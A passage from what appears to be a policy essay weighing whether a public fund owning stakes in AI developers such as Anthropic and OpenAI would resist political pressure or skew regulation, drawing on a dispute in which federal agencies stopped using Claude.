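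A 5% public stake in Anthropic might have had the opposite effect, because Hegseth's order would then have harmed a company the public partly owned. Such a stake can protect a company from an angry official, but it could also discourage a regulator with a legitimate complaint from acting.

Kalash proposes separating the fund from the agencies that buy and regulate AI. The dispute gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Congress gave both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission some independence from the President, yet both followed Trump's post. The next day, the nuclear regulator refused a request to use Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic conceded that there was no evidence that the Federal Reserve's board had joined in, so a fund with the central bank's stronger legal protection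 might resist such pressure better. This evidence is weak, because the National Endowment for the Arts, which lacks that protection, did not join in either.

The size of the stake may matter less than which companies it covers. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it has a financial interest in every profitable AI company. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's profits by $1 billion, the Treasury would lose $210 million in tax, and a 5% public stake would add only about $40 million to that loss. But the tax rate is the same for all companies, so the government gains little when a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI. If it held shares in OpenAI alone, it would gain from every such move. A fund that held the same percentage of every large AI developer would remove most of this incentive to favour one company over another, though it would still profit if the whole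 industry avoided a costly rule.
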